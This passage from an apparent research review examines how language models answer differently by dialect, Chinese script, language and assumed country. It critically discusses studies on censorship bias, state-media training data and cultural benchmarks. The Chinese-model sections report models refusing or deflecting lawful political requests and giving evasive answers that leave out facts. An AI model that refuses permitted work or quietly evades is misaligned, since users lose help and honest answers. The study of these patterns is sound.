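To test whether the models were reacting only to unfamiliar wording, Bui and colleagues altered about half the words in the standard German texts with typing errors or random substitutions. On every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against the dialect than against the altered text, though not always significantly. Hofmann and colleagues likewise concluded that a general bias against non-standard text could not explain their results.

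The evidence fits better with the models reacting to who they infer the writer is than with them reacting to unfamiliar wording. In the German study, telling the models that one writer "writes in Alemannic German dialect" produced more bias than real dialect text did in most of the comparisons. The label contains no unfamiliar wording, so the models must have been using an association with the people who write that way. Alexei's questions about science were also in good English, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the responses to them either.

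To find out whether the user's wording or identity drives refusals, researchers could send a model the same borderline but harmless request in four forms: the standard variety, the standard variety with typing errors, the other variety, and the standard variety with a note saying where the user comes from. Compared with the plain standard form, more refusals for the typing errors would point to wording, and more for the note would point to identity.

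A word with two meanings, like *rapariga* in Marta's question, needs a different check, because the problem should disappear when the user replaces the word. A well-known Spanish example is *coger*, which is the everyday verb for taking or catching something in Spain but a vulgar word for having sex in Mexico and Argentina. A single list of forbidden words for all of Spanish will therefore be wrong for either Spain or Mexico. A crude filter built on Mexican examples might block a Spaniard who asks where her teenage son can *coger* the school bus, and one built on examples from Spain might let a Mexican obscenity through.

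A large language model should do better, since the mention of a bus makes the meaning clear. Wuhrmann and colleagues note that current models have largely solved XSTest, a well-known English test of over-refusal that includes questions like the one about killing a process. But English-speaking developers knew that "kill" has a double meaning and could test for it, whereas a developer whose Spanish examples all come from Mexico may never think to test a sentence about the school bus.

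## Political answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Researchers testing whether a chatbot treats two communities differently usually have to change a question's wording along with the language variety. In Chinese, they can keep the wording and change only the script. "Tell me about Taiwan" is 告诉我关于台湾的事 in Simplified characters and 告訴我關於台灣的事 in Traditional ones. The words, the grammar and five of the nine characters are identical. The other four characters have different computer codes, so the model receives a different input.

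The government of mainland China, where people write in Simplified characters, tightly controls what they can publish online, while the internet in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where people write in Traditional characters, has been much freer. If a model's political answers change with the script, censorship of its training text is an obvious possible cause.

Comparing answers in the two scripts is an imperfect experiment. Singaporeans and many Chinese people overseas also write Simplified characters, developers probably have less Traditional text to train on, and a prompt converted from one script to the other can keep the original region's vocabulary. People in Taipei and Beijing would also probably disagree about politics even without censorship.

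### Seven Western models

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on text that censors have cut or altered, or whose writers censored themselves. Such a model may rarely express the forbidden views, even if its developer never meant to suppress them. Training text does include some of this material. They found content from 325 of 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use.

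Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Every prompt had the form "Tell me about X". The researchers filled in X with 582 keywords that trigger censorship on Chinese platforms, 500 names from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners in China, and 65 hand-picked political, religious and American topics. As a control, they also used 491 random nouns with no political meaning. They put each prompt to each model ten times in each script.

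They compared the answers in four ways:

- They counted refusals, by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".
- A program scored how positive and how negative each answer was. They added the two scores to measure how opinionated it was.
- A second program, which they trained to tell articles in Baidu Baike (a censored mainland encyclopedia) from articles in Chinese Wikipedia, classed each answer as censored or uncensored.
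- They measured how closely the answers associated each subject with 140 positive and negative adjectives.

In some published examples, the answers in the two scripts differ sharply, but these examples are hand-picked and the overall results are less clear. Asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their festivals, music and handicrafts, and mentioned some tension with the Han majority. In Traditional characters, it wrote about camps, surveillance and genocide.

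The table gives each model's refusals to Chinese prompts. The last column lists the other measures on which the Simplified answers were significantly blander or closer to censored text. It omits any measure on which the answers about random nouns differed significantly in the same way.

| Model | Refusals, Traditional | Refusals, Simplified | Other differences, absent for random nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
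| GPT-4o | 524 | 726 | Censored-text program, adjectives |
| GPT-4o Mini | 282 | 220 | Opinion |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4,392 | 2,665 | Censored-text program |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 677 | 905 | Censored-text program |
| Llama 3.2 | 267 | 237 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,511 | 1,078 | Opinion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,182 | 2,019 | None |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show censorship bias. Their control doesn't support this for Llama 3.2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least on Chinese prompts, because every significant difference between the two scripts in those models also appeared for random nouns. Whatever makes a model write differently about "spoon" in the two scripts may also make it write differently about Xi Jinping.

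Of the 28 comparisons across seven models and four measures, 17 showed a significant difference. Six of those differences also appeared for random nouns, and another three were higher refusal rates in Traditional. That leaves eight that fit the theory, three of them in GPT-4o. This is more than chance would usually produce, but the significance tests on refusals were too likely to find a difference, because they treated ten answers to the same prompt as independent. It would also be better to test directly whether the gap between the scripts is larger for sensitive subjects than for nouns, since a gap can exist for both and still be much larger for the sensitive ones.

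The Claude models produced the opposite result on one measure. The program classed almost none of their Simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of their Traditional ones. The statistical test could detect only a difference in the expected direction, so this result counted as no evidence for that difference when it was evidence against it.

The random nouns also can't rule out ordinary political disagreement as an explanation. They show whether a model generally writes more blandly in Simplified, but things like spoons aren't a political issue in Taiwan or on the mainland. A better control would use subjects that the two publics disagree about but the Chinese government doesn't try to control, if enough of those exist.

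In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues asked the questions in English and told the models which script to answer in. This reduced the differences in most models, especially on the censored-text measure, but six of the seven still gave significantly more opinionated answers in Traditional Chinese. The script of the answer therefore seems to matter as well as the script of the question.

### More refusals in Traditional Chinese

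The seven models refused 9,835 times in Traditional Chinese and 7,850 times in Simplified. Most of that difference comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Without it, the totals are 5,443 in Traditional and 5,185 in Simplified. Ahmed and colleagues write that only GPT-4o refused more often in Simplified when the prompt was in Chinese, but their table shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro did too.

If censored text makes a model more guarded, we would expect it to refuse more often in Simplified Chinese. But Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as potential evidence of censorship bias. Their results are weak evidence for the theory because they could count both GPT-4o's higher refusal rate in Simplified and Claude 3.5 Haiku's higher rate in Traditional as support.

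The argument could still hold if a model has learned only harmless things about a banned subject in Simplified Chinese. It could then answer in Simplified without mentioning anything dangerous, while a fuller answer in Traditional might set off a safety filter. This could have happened with Gemini, because the count of refusals includes errors from Google's interface. But nobody has tested this explanation, and uneven safety training in the two scripts would explain the refusals just as well.

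Many of the refusals were probably not about politics, since sexual terms drew more refusals than any other category. A search for "I'm sorry" could also count a model as refusing when it admits it has never heard of someone, which would be the right answer for many of the 500 prisoners. On balance, the refusal counts are best left out of the case for censorship bias. The main evidence is then the blander answers from some of the models.

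### Questions without names or places

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, avoided censored keywords, which might trigger a special response unrepresentative of a model's ordinary behaviour. They had a language model turn each of 1,200 news stories in Traditional Chinese into a general question with no names, dates or places. A story about layoffs at a particular factory, for example, would become a question about the wider effects of layoffs. They then put every question, in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and to OpenAI's o3-mini-high. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained Chinese state propaganda or anti-American sentiment.

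| Answers flagged | Simplified | Traditional | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, propaganda | 6.83% | 2.42% | 0.08% |
| o3-mini-high, propaganda | 4.83% | 1.58% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, anti-American | 5.00% | 2.42% | 0.42% |
| o3-mini-high, anti-American | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two companies' models, but for propaganda the script made a bigger difference. Each model's rate was about three times as high in Simplified as in Traditional, while DeepSeek's was only about one and a half times OpenAI's in either script. On questions about international relations, the judge flagged 23% of DeepSeek's Simplified answers and 17% of OpenAI's. OpenAI has no obvious reason under Chinese law to train its model to repeat official slogans in Simplified characters, so the training text is a more likely explanation. Only DeepSeek's model, however,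 showed any anti-American sentiment.

The judge set a low bar for "propaganda", flagging any answer that scored at least 1 on a scale of 0 to 3 for any of five features, including choice of sources and use of slogans. A model might be flagged for illustrating a point with a successful Chinese policy, even if it used that example because someone writing in Simplified probably lives in China. Huang and colleagues did notice that DeepSeek often chose favourable Chinese examples.

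One person checked a sample of the judgements and agreed with 80% of the propaganda flags for DeepSeek and 87% for o3-mini-high. The paper describes checking 30 flagged answers per model, but the published figures are consistent only with 15. DeepSeek also sometimes answered questions written in Traditional characters in Simplified ones, which may have raised its figure for Traditional. The threefold difference is probably too large to be caused by these problems alone, although GPT-4o may judge the same answer differently depending on the script.

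### Models made in China

Chinese developers must also follow explicit rules. Measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit it from producing content that incites subversion or separatism. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before releasing it.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each question 100 times in Simplified Chinese and, for every model except Baidu's Ernie Bot, 100 times in English.

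In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Every model Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models. If censored training text alone explained the refusals, switching to English should have removed more of them.

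Pan and Xu also looked at 30 of the questions on less sensitive subjects, which people in China can read about on Baidu. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often, and the difference from the American models shrank. General caution or weaker technology would have affected these questions too.

The models' release dates are also consistent with the rules having an effect. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the measures took effect. But it also came from a university, and one early model is too little to establish a trend. Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

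Some of the restriction showed up in wrong or evasive answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the national firewall and avoided the question without admitting it, replying that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". The mistake about Liu could be an error by an early model, but the answer on censorship looks more like a learned evasion. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

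Comparisons between countries depend heavily on which models represent each country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer Chinese models with four American ones on harmful requests, such as help with rigging an election. The Chinese models seemed especially likely to refuse the political requests. But when the researchers reassigned the eight models to the two countries in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

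### Refusals, deflections and half-answers

Liu and colleagues got much clearer results by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests from "an ordinary citizen" who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help organising other people, such as for a petition or a strike, and others asked only for help writing an opinion piece. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

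The difference was large. These are the shares that the models refused when the request was in English:

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it pointed the user to official channels instead.

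The Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help with organising people and 33% of those for help with expressing an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise people even when the user wanted to support the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate criticism but suppress attempts to get people to act together. The models separated the two less sharply, though, and still refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

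The American models also refused, so a refusal about China isn't necessarily due to Chinese censorship. Their developers don't have to protect the Chinese government, but a model might refuse for the user's sake, because someone who organises a protest in Beijing could go to prison. Concern for the user could also explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but it would hardly explain why they refused to help supporters of the government so often.

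Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad fell from 62 percentage points to 18. Refusal rates alone might suggest that the models distinguish much less between Chinese and foreign politics when the user writes in Chinese.

But counting only refusals missed a large part of the restriction, mainly in Chinese, because the models also deflected, giving less than full help without refusing. Liu and colleagues describe 23% of the political answers in Chinese as deflections, compared with 2% in English. When they counted deflections as failures to help, the difference between requests set in China and those set abroad rose from 18 to 32 points.

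Liu and colleagues' main text includes answers that send the user to official channels under "deflection", but their coding rules counted an answer that did only this as a refusal. The 23% must therefore consist mostly of hedged answers that gave part of the help requested. Some of the hedges may have been sensible, such as a reminder to check the rules for permits. The number of pure deflections among the refusals is unknown. Two AI systems also coded the Chinese answers, and their disagreements have not yet been settled, so the exact percentages may change.

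Even with the hedged answers included, the difference was smaller in Chinese than in English. The models may have been more helpful about China in Chinese, or more guarded about other countries, and the difference alone can't show which. The experiment also didn't compare the two scripts, so it doesn't show whether a user in Taipei would get as many hedged answers as one in Shanghai.

### Training a model on state news

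All the studies so far compare models whose training text nobody outside the companies has seen. To find out how censored or government-written text affects a model, researchers have to choose the training text themselves.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, did this with Llama 2, which had seen relatively little Chinese. They gave copies of it further pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

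- news articles that followed a script from the central government,
- other articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates,
- ordinary Chinese web pages that did not match either.

They then gave every copy the same kind of fine-tuning in English, asked each one 144 questions about China, and compared its answers with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

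This is the best causal evidence available, because the researchers changed only the text. Scripted news also had an effect beyond that of ordinary web pages, which answers an objection to the script studies that Chinese people may simply write more favourably about their country.

These results don't show how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot. The scripted articles were added in one block near the end of training, to a model with little other Chinese text to balance them. The same articles might have much less effect if they were scattered among trillions of words. The 80% figure also measures only how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

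Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection drawn from Common Crawl, shared long passages with scripted news or with articles from a government propaganda app. That is 3.1 million documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

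Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media word for word between 3% and 10% of the time, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. Waight and colleagues then compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who saw both answers in the same language, judged the one from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer from the Chinese prompt about half the time. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure for GPT-4o was 84%, higher than for GPT-3.5.

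In the training experiment, scripted news in Simplified characters also made the model's answers more favourable in other languages, most of all in Traditional Chinese, which shares the most tokens with Simplified. A user in Taiwan can therefore get answers shaped by mainland state media without typing a Simplified character. If mainland propaganda has made answers in both scripts more favourable, the difference between them will understate its total effect.

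### Restriction by the developer and censorship before training

A Chinese-language user can get a guarded or one-sided answer for at least two reasons. The developer may have restricted the model on purpose, by training it to refuse certain requests or by putting a filter in front of it. Even if the developer added no restrictions, the model may have learned from text that the state had censored or written.

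Deliberate restriction should depend mostly on who made the model. It should appear in every language the developer cares about, concentrate on subjects the authorities consider dangerous, and often take the form of a refusal or deflection. The refusals Pan and Xu measured fit this pattern well, as do the Chinese models' very different responses to the same petition in Canada and China.

The effect of censored text should depend mostly on the language or script, and it should appear in models from any country. The model would give a fluent answer with a favourable slant or with the awkward facts missing, much like ChatGPT's description of Uyghur handicrafts, and would rarely refuse. The propaganda that Huang and colleagues found in an OpenAI model fits this pattern, and Waight and colleagues showed in a training experiment that such text can produce the slant.

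Training data and deliberate restriction overlap in practice. Chinese rules also cover training data, and regulators reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" during an enforcement campaign in 2025. Under such rules, choosing training text becomes a form of deliberate restriction. Chinese developers may also use more mainland text to begin with. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), which compared models' opinions of political figures, notes more generally that a developer's region influences its data, languages and moderation together, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences.

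A third explanation is that, as with dialects, the model may be tailoring its answers to what it infers about the user, in this case that someone who writes Simplified characters lives in mainland China. This would require neither censorship nor bad intentions. Researchers could test it by stating in a Simplified prompt that the user lives in Singapore and checking whether the answers become less favourable to Beijing.

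For models with public weights, researchers should also be able to separate the first two routes by putting the same questions in both scripts to the base model and the finished chatbot. A slant already present in the base model must come from the pretraining text, while refusals that appear only in the finished chatbot must come from later training. Refusals that appear on the company's website but not in the downloaded model are probably caused by a filter, which wouldn't affect people who run the model themselves.

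## Whose customs and institutions the model assumes

The answers to many nonpolitical questions, such as the cost of a clinic visit, the rules for a police search or the right gift for a wedding, depend on the user's country. People often ask these questions without saying where they live, so the model has to assume a country. Even when the user names one, the model's information about it may come mainly from what officials and outsiders have written.

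### Testing models on the two Koreas

Park and colleagues built LENS, a benchmark of 1,765 questions, to test models on their understanding of North Korea. In May 2026 they ran it on 14 models: eight American, four Chinese and two South Korean.

The 708 language questions cover mathematics and science, so the right answer is the same in both Koreas. Just over half come from North Korean textbooks. Each question exists in English, Southern Korean and Northern Korean, and former teachers from the North checked the Northern wording.

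The 675 perspective questions are multiple-choice, and the correct answer depends on which Korea the prompt names. One question is whether people can freely object when a government policy conflicts with their values. The correct answer is "guarantee of freedom of expression" for South Korea and "unconditional enforcement" for North Korea.

The 382 knowledge questions require short answers drawn from North Korean books. One asks what North Korea calls the crime of trading in stolen goods.

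| LENS questions | Average of 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Science, in English | 42% | 62% |
| Science, in Southern Korean | 40% | 62% |
| Science, in Northern Korean | 38% | 61% |
| Life in the South, four options | 75% | 85% |
| Life in the North, four options | 70% | 84% |
| Northern books, exact wording | 21% | 42% |
| Northern books, any wording that identifies the right thing | 32% | 57% |

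Nearly all of the gap between 75% for the South and 70% for the North comes from the six Chinese and South Korean models, which averaged 74% and 63%. The eight American models averaged 76% and 75%. K-EXAONE, from the South Korean company LG, got 64% for the South and 49% for the North, so building a model for South Korean users apparently does little to teach it about life in North Korea.

The knowledge scores stand out from the others, but the drop from 70% to 21% is a poor measure of how much harder the subject is, because a guesser gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right and almost none of the short-answer ones. Some of the questions are also poor tests of knowledge about North Korea. One asks for the capital of Belgium, and under exact scoring only the Northern spelling of "Brussels" counts. Nearly half of the questions come from dictionaries published in 1985. Even so,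 there were 141 questions out of 382 that no model answered correctly under exact scoring, and most of the wrong answers named a different person, event or concept.

*The Culture Funnel* (2026) provides a rough check using another benchmark, BLEnD, which covers everyday matters such as food and family life. A model fine-tuned on cultural data scored 38.8% for South Korea and 28.1% for North Korea, compared with 66.5% for the United States. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the gap between the two Koreas isn't entirely due to how Park and colleagues chose their questions.

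### Mistakes about life in the North

Park and colleagues read through the 130 perspective questions that models most often got wrong. These are examples of three kinds of mistake, with the answers paraphrased:

| Mistake | Question about the North | Right answer in LENS | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking official descriptions as practice | How good is health care for mothers and children? | Poor | High-level care from the state |
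| Assuming liberal-democratic protections | What happens when suspects won't incriminate themselves? | Forced statements and physical abuse | Police explain the right to remain silent |
| Stereotyping | How harshly does the state punish drug or human trafficking? | Offenders escape punishment through bribes | Possibly with life imprisonment |

Relying on text alone makes it easy to confuse official descriptions with practice. North Korea's government publishes its constitution and praises its free clinics, but patients cannot publish accounts of having to buy their own medicine.

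The stereotyping example is less convincing. Park and colleagues read the wrong answer as a sign that models represent the North as uniformly strict and overlook its informal exceptions. But a model might also choose life imprisonment because it relies on the criminal law as written, which would be the same mistake as relying on the official description of the clinics. Both answers could also be true for different offenders.

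Across all the perspective tests, 66% of the wrong answers were the right answer for the other Korea, compared with about 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong options. The models often seem to identify what the two countries disagree about but give the wrong country's answer.

### What the answer key measures

Every perspective question comes from a South Korean publication, and 413 of the 675 come from a white paper on human rights in North Korea. Two defectors reviewed the North Korean answers. Where the North Korean state's claims conflict with residents' experience, the correct answer reflects the residents' experience, and the official version is usually one of the wrong options.

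That choice makes sense for a chatbot that advises aid workers, who need to know what a clinic is really like. But it means LENS measures agreement with defectors and Southern reports. Human rights reports concentrate on abuses, and people who fled may have had worse lives than people who stayed. Park and colleagues acknowledge this selection problem, and nobody can run an independent survey in Pyongyang to measure it. A single right answer also can't describe life for both an official's family in the capital and a farmer near the Chinese border.

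The answer key may also favor pessimistic options. In most of the six perspective questions that Park and colleagues print as examples, the correct Northern answer is the bleakest of the four or close to it. The model is also instructed to choose the option that most clearly reflects the North's characteristics. It could therefore do well by always picking the grimmest option, without knowing anything about the country. Applying that rule to all 675 questions would show how much of the 70% it can explain.

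The two Koreas also seem to get different treatment. The Southern answers in the examples include formal guarantees such as freedom of expression, although South Korea's National Security Act makes it a crime to praise the North. A model that described every country by its laws would do well on the South and badly on the North, which could account for some of the gap in the scores.

An answer key based on official doctrine would test whether a model knows what the state expects people to say. Someone translating Northern documents or teaching a class about propaganda would need a model that knows this. The knowledge questions already work this way. In one of them, the correct answer for the leader's title as the centre of the "sociopolitical organism" is "supreme brain". To score well overall, a model has to reproduce doctrine in one part of the benchmark and reject it in another.

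Park and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting wherever a model allowed it, and asked for only the answer. Many of the science questions need several steps of calculation, so the science scores probably understate what the same models can do for ordinary users. With reasoning on, models might also account more often for differences between a law and its enforcement.

Multiple-choice questions could understate a model's bias toward English-speaking countries, because the options include answers the model would not have produced by itself. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared multiple choice with free writing in versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Without any information about local norms, the models scored 22 to 26 percentage points higher for English-speaking countries than for others when they wrote freely. The difference was at most 11 points when they chose from options.

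### Why a Northern persona made the answers worse

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Park and colleagues repeated the perspective questions with the model in the role of a citizen born and raised in North or South Korea. This made no difference on average for the South, but accuracy fell from 70% to 63% for the North, where only K-EXAONE improved.

Comparing each model's answers with and without the persona shows where the loss came from. There were 9,450 such pairs for each country.

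| Country | Wrong answers the persona corrected | Right answers the persona spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 233 | 231 |
| North Korea | 169 | 873 |

In 640 of the 873 new errors, the models switched to the South Korean answer. Park and colleagues conclude that the persona leads models towards a more familiar outsider's view of North Korea.

The wording of the prompts suggests another explanation. The plain prompt neutrally asks for a resident's viewpoint. The persona prompt calls the model "comrade" and talks about "our Korea", so it sounds like an official speaking to a citizen. A real North Korean would be wise to give the official answer in that situation. The model may therefore be playing its role well and losing marks because the answer key treats official answers as wrong.

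The 640 switches to Southern answers do not necessarily contradict this, because the Southern answer and the official Northern one can be the same. For example, North Korea's constitution also promises freedom of speech. When the model in its Northern role chooses "guarantee of freedom of expression", it could be shifting towards a South Korean view or repeating North Korea's official position, and the published counts don't distinguish between the two. Researchers could mark which Southern options the North also claims officially, then test a persona who is talking privately to an old friend.

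Giving a model a national persona adds no facts about the country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) notes that naming a country in a prompt can move a model either towards what people there think or towards what others say about them. There is plenty of text about North Koreans but very little by them, so a model given a North Korean persona has little to draw on except the accounts of the state and the outside world.

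### Which country a model picks when nobody names one

Users more often ask questions without naming a country. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions that name no place, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and told each model to choose the place itself. They asked eight models the questions in 24 languages and had another model list the countries in the answers.

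The models chose a country where the language of the question is official about two-thirds of the time. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. When they chose another country, five of the eight named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini named the two equally often. Even in English, the models named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. Perhaps this is because a lot of English text explains Japanese customs to outsiders, while Americans seldom explain their own.

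Which culture a model favours also depends on how researchers ask. When *DiSCo* (2026) gave six models a fixed list of 12 cultures and no other context, they chose the British or American option about 35% of the time. An even spread across the 12 cultures would have given 17%.

For each language spoken in several countries, the table shows what share of the models' choices among those countries went to one of them.

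| Language of the question | References to countries where it is official | Country | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,110 | China | 94% |
| German | 7,359 | Germany | 94% |
| Portuguese | 7,719 | Brazil | 80% |
| French | 5,956 | France | 78% |
| English | 3,223 | United States | 63% |
| Spanish | 6,935 | Mexico | 41% |

Brazil's 80% is close to its share of the world's Portuguese speakers, so in one sense the models treat it fairly, but someone in Lisbon will still usually get an answer about Brazil. Population can't explain the French result, because France has only about a fifth of the world's French speakers. In English, all but 177 of the references were to the United States, India or Britain, which left very few for Nigeria, Canada, Australia and every other country.

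The questions used only one version of each language, so the results can't show whether European Portuguese would prompt more mentions of Portugal, or Traditional characters more mentions of Taiwan. For Korean, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues give one total for all countries where it is official, so readers can't separate the figures for North and South Korea.

Nobody can say which country is the right answer to a question about traditional dances, but a wrong emergency number is plainly wrong. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 factual questions in 12 languages without naming a country. They measured how well each country fared against others that share its language:

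regional bias = country's share of the matches in the models' answers ÷ country's share of the matches in the answer key

A value above 1 means the models favour the country. In Spanish they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and neglected Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Countries with larger populations tended to have higher values, but population (on a logarithmic scale) explained only 41% of the variation. One answer to the Spanish question about the emergency number was 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain, where the number is 112.

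Models also tend to assume a particular country's laws. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese on subjects such as unemployment insurance. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of their English answers and China's rules in 53.3% of their Chinese answers. All seven models showed this pattern, whether their developer was American or Chinese.

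Without that instruction, the models assumed a single country's rules less often. The American models assumed American rules in 29% of their English answers, and mostly compared several countries or kept to general principles. In Chinese, they assumed China's rules in 43% of their answers. At most about 1% of the answers in Chinese assumed the rules of a country other than China or the United States. Wang and Suresh wrote the Chinese prompts in Simplified characters, so a Singaporean who asked about unemployment insurance in Simplified characters would probably get China's rules or a general explanation.

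A model can also identify where a user comes from but not use that information in its response. In a small test in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), a Qwen model easily identified the user's culture from conversations in Korean, French and Portuguese. Yet it gave prices in US dollars 29% of the time when the conversations contained no other clues.

### What later training changes

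Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared eight base models with their finished versions, in English only. These are the average numbers of references over the 1,320 questions:

| Country | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| Mexico | 34 | 14 |

The finished models named more countries than their base versions, 149 on average against 116, but in seven of the eight pairs their references were more heavily concentrated on a few countries. In the OLMo models, whose developers also publish the intermediate versions, most of the shift happened during supervised fine-tuning. In the smaller OLMo 2, references to the United States rose from 97 to 520 at that stage, then to only 566 after preference tuning. This fits the earlier finding that alignment moved models' opinions towards American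 ones.

The comparison is imperfect because a base model needs examples before it will answer questions. Its prompt therefore included sample answers about two countries, and the researchers discarded any reply that repeated one of them. However, when they gave three finished OLMo models the same prompt, the preference for the United States and Japan largely remained.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that later training made models include the American answer more often, even in other languages, but usually reduced the differences between countries that share a language. Both changes seem to occur because finished models list answers for several countries. The United States is usually on the list, and smaller countries have a better chance of appearing.

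Giving the American answer alongside the correct local one is much less harmful than giving a wrong answer. Someone in Seoul who gets both South Korea's dialling code and America's loses only a few seconds. Across the models, 17.5% of responses added the American answer unnecessarily, while 6.5% replaced the local answer with it.

### Answering differently by language

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) tested whether models make the same moral judgements in every language, as they should if they simply translated American assumptions. It used a questionnaire that psychologists give to people. Respondents rate 36 statements from 1 to 5 according to how well each describes them, and the ratings produce scores for six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people for what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1,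 answered it 100 times in each of eight languages.

GPT-4o mini averaged 4.64 on care in English, French, Spanish and Russian, and 4.27 in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. On equality, it averaged lower in the first four languages (2.59) than in the others (3.08). Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language and don't impose English norms everywhere.

The follow-up comparisons weaken that conclusion. Most differences between English and one other language were not statistically significant, with Spanish the clearest exception. The models may therefore stay closer to English than the overall result suggests.

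Aksoy then compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. The models' answers changed with the language, but no model matched the human scores in every language. The largest mismatches were in Arabic and Japanese.

A model's answers can vary between languages as much as people's do and still be less accurate than those of a model that doesn't adapt. Suppose speakers of one language rate loyalty at 4 on average, and speakers of another rate it at 3. A model that gives 3 in the first language and 4 in the second varies as much as the people do, but it is wrong by one point in both. A model that gives 3.5 in both languages is wrong by only half a point.

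A model's answers can differ between languages because of how a question was translated, or because of the texts in which its key words usually appear, without reflecting anyone's moral views. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested for a link to real life by having models rate the morality of short stories in nine languages. If the models had absorbed each community's experience with its courts and officials, their ratings should have differed more between languages for stories about institutions than for other stories, but the differences were no larger.

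*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is the best test of whether models match real communities. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do things like flirt, talk or read a newspaper in various situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating. On average, the models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the actual ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect.

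Asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, in a smaller set of societies. Eriksson and colleagues then tried every combination of four societies and four languages. Prompts in the other languages made the models' estimates vary more between societies than English prompts did. The extra variation brought the estimates closer to the real differences in only two of the four models.

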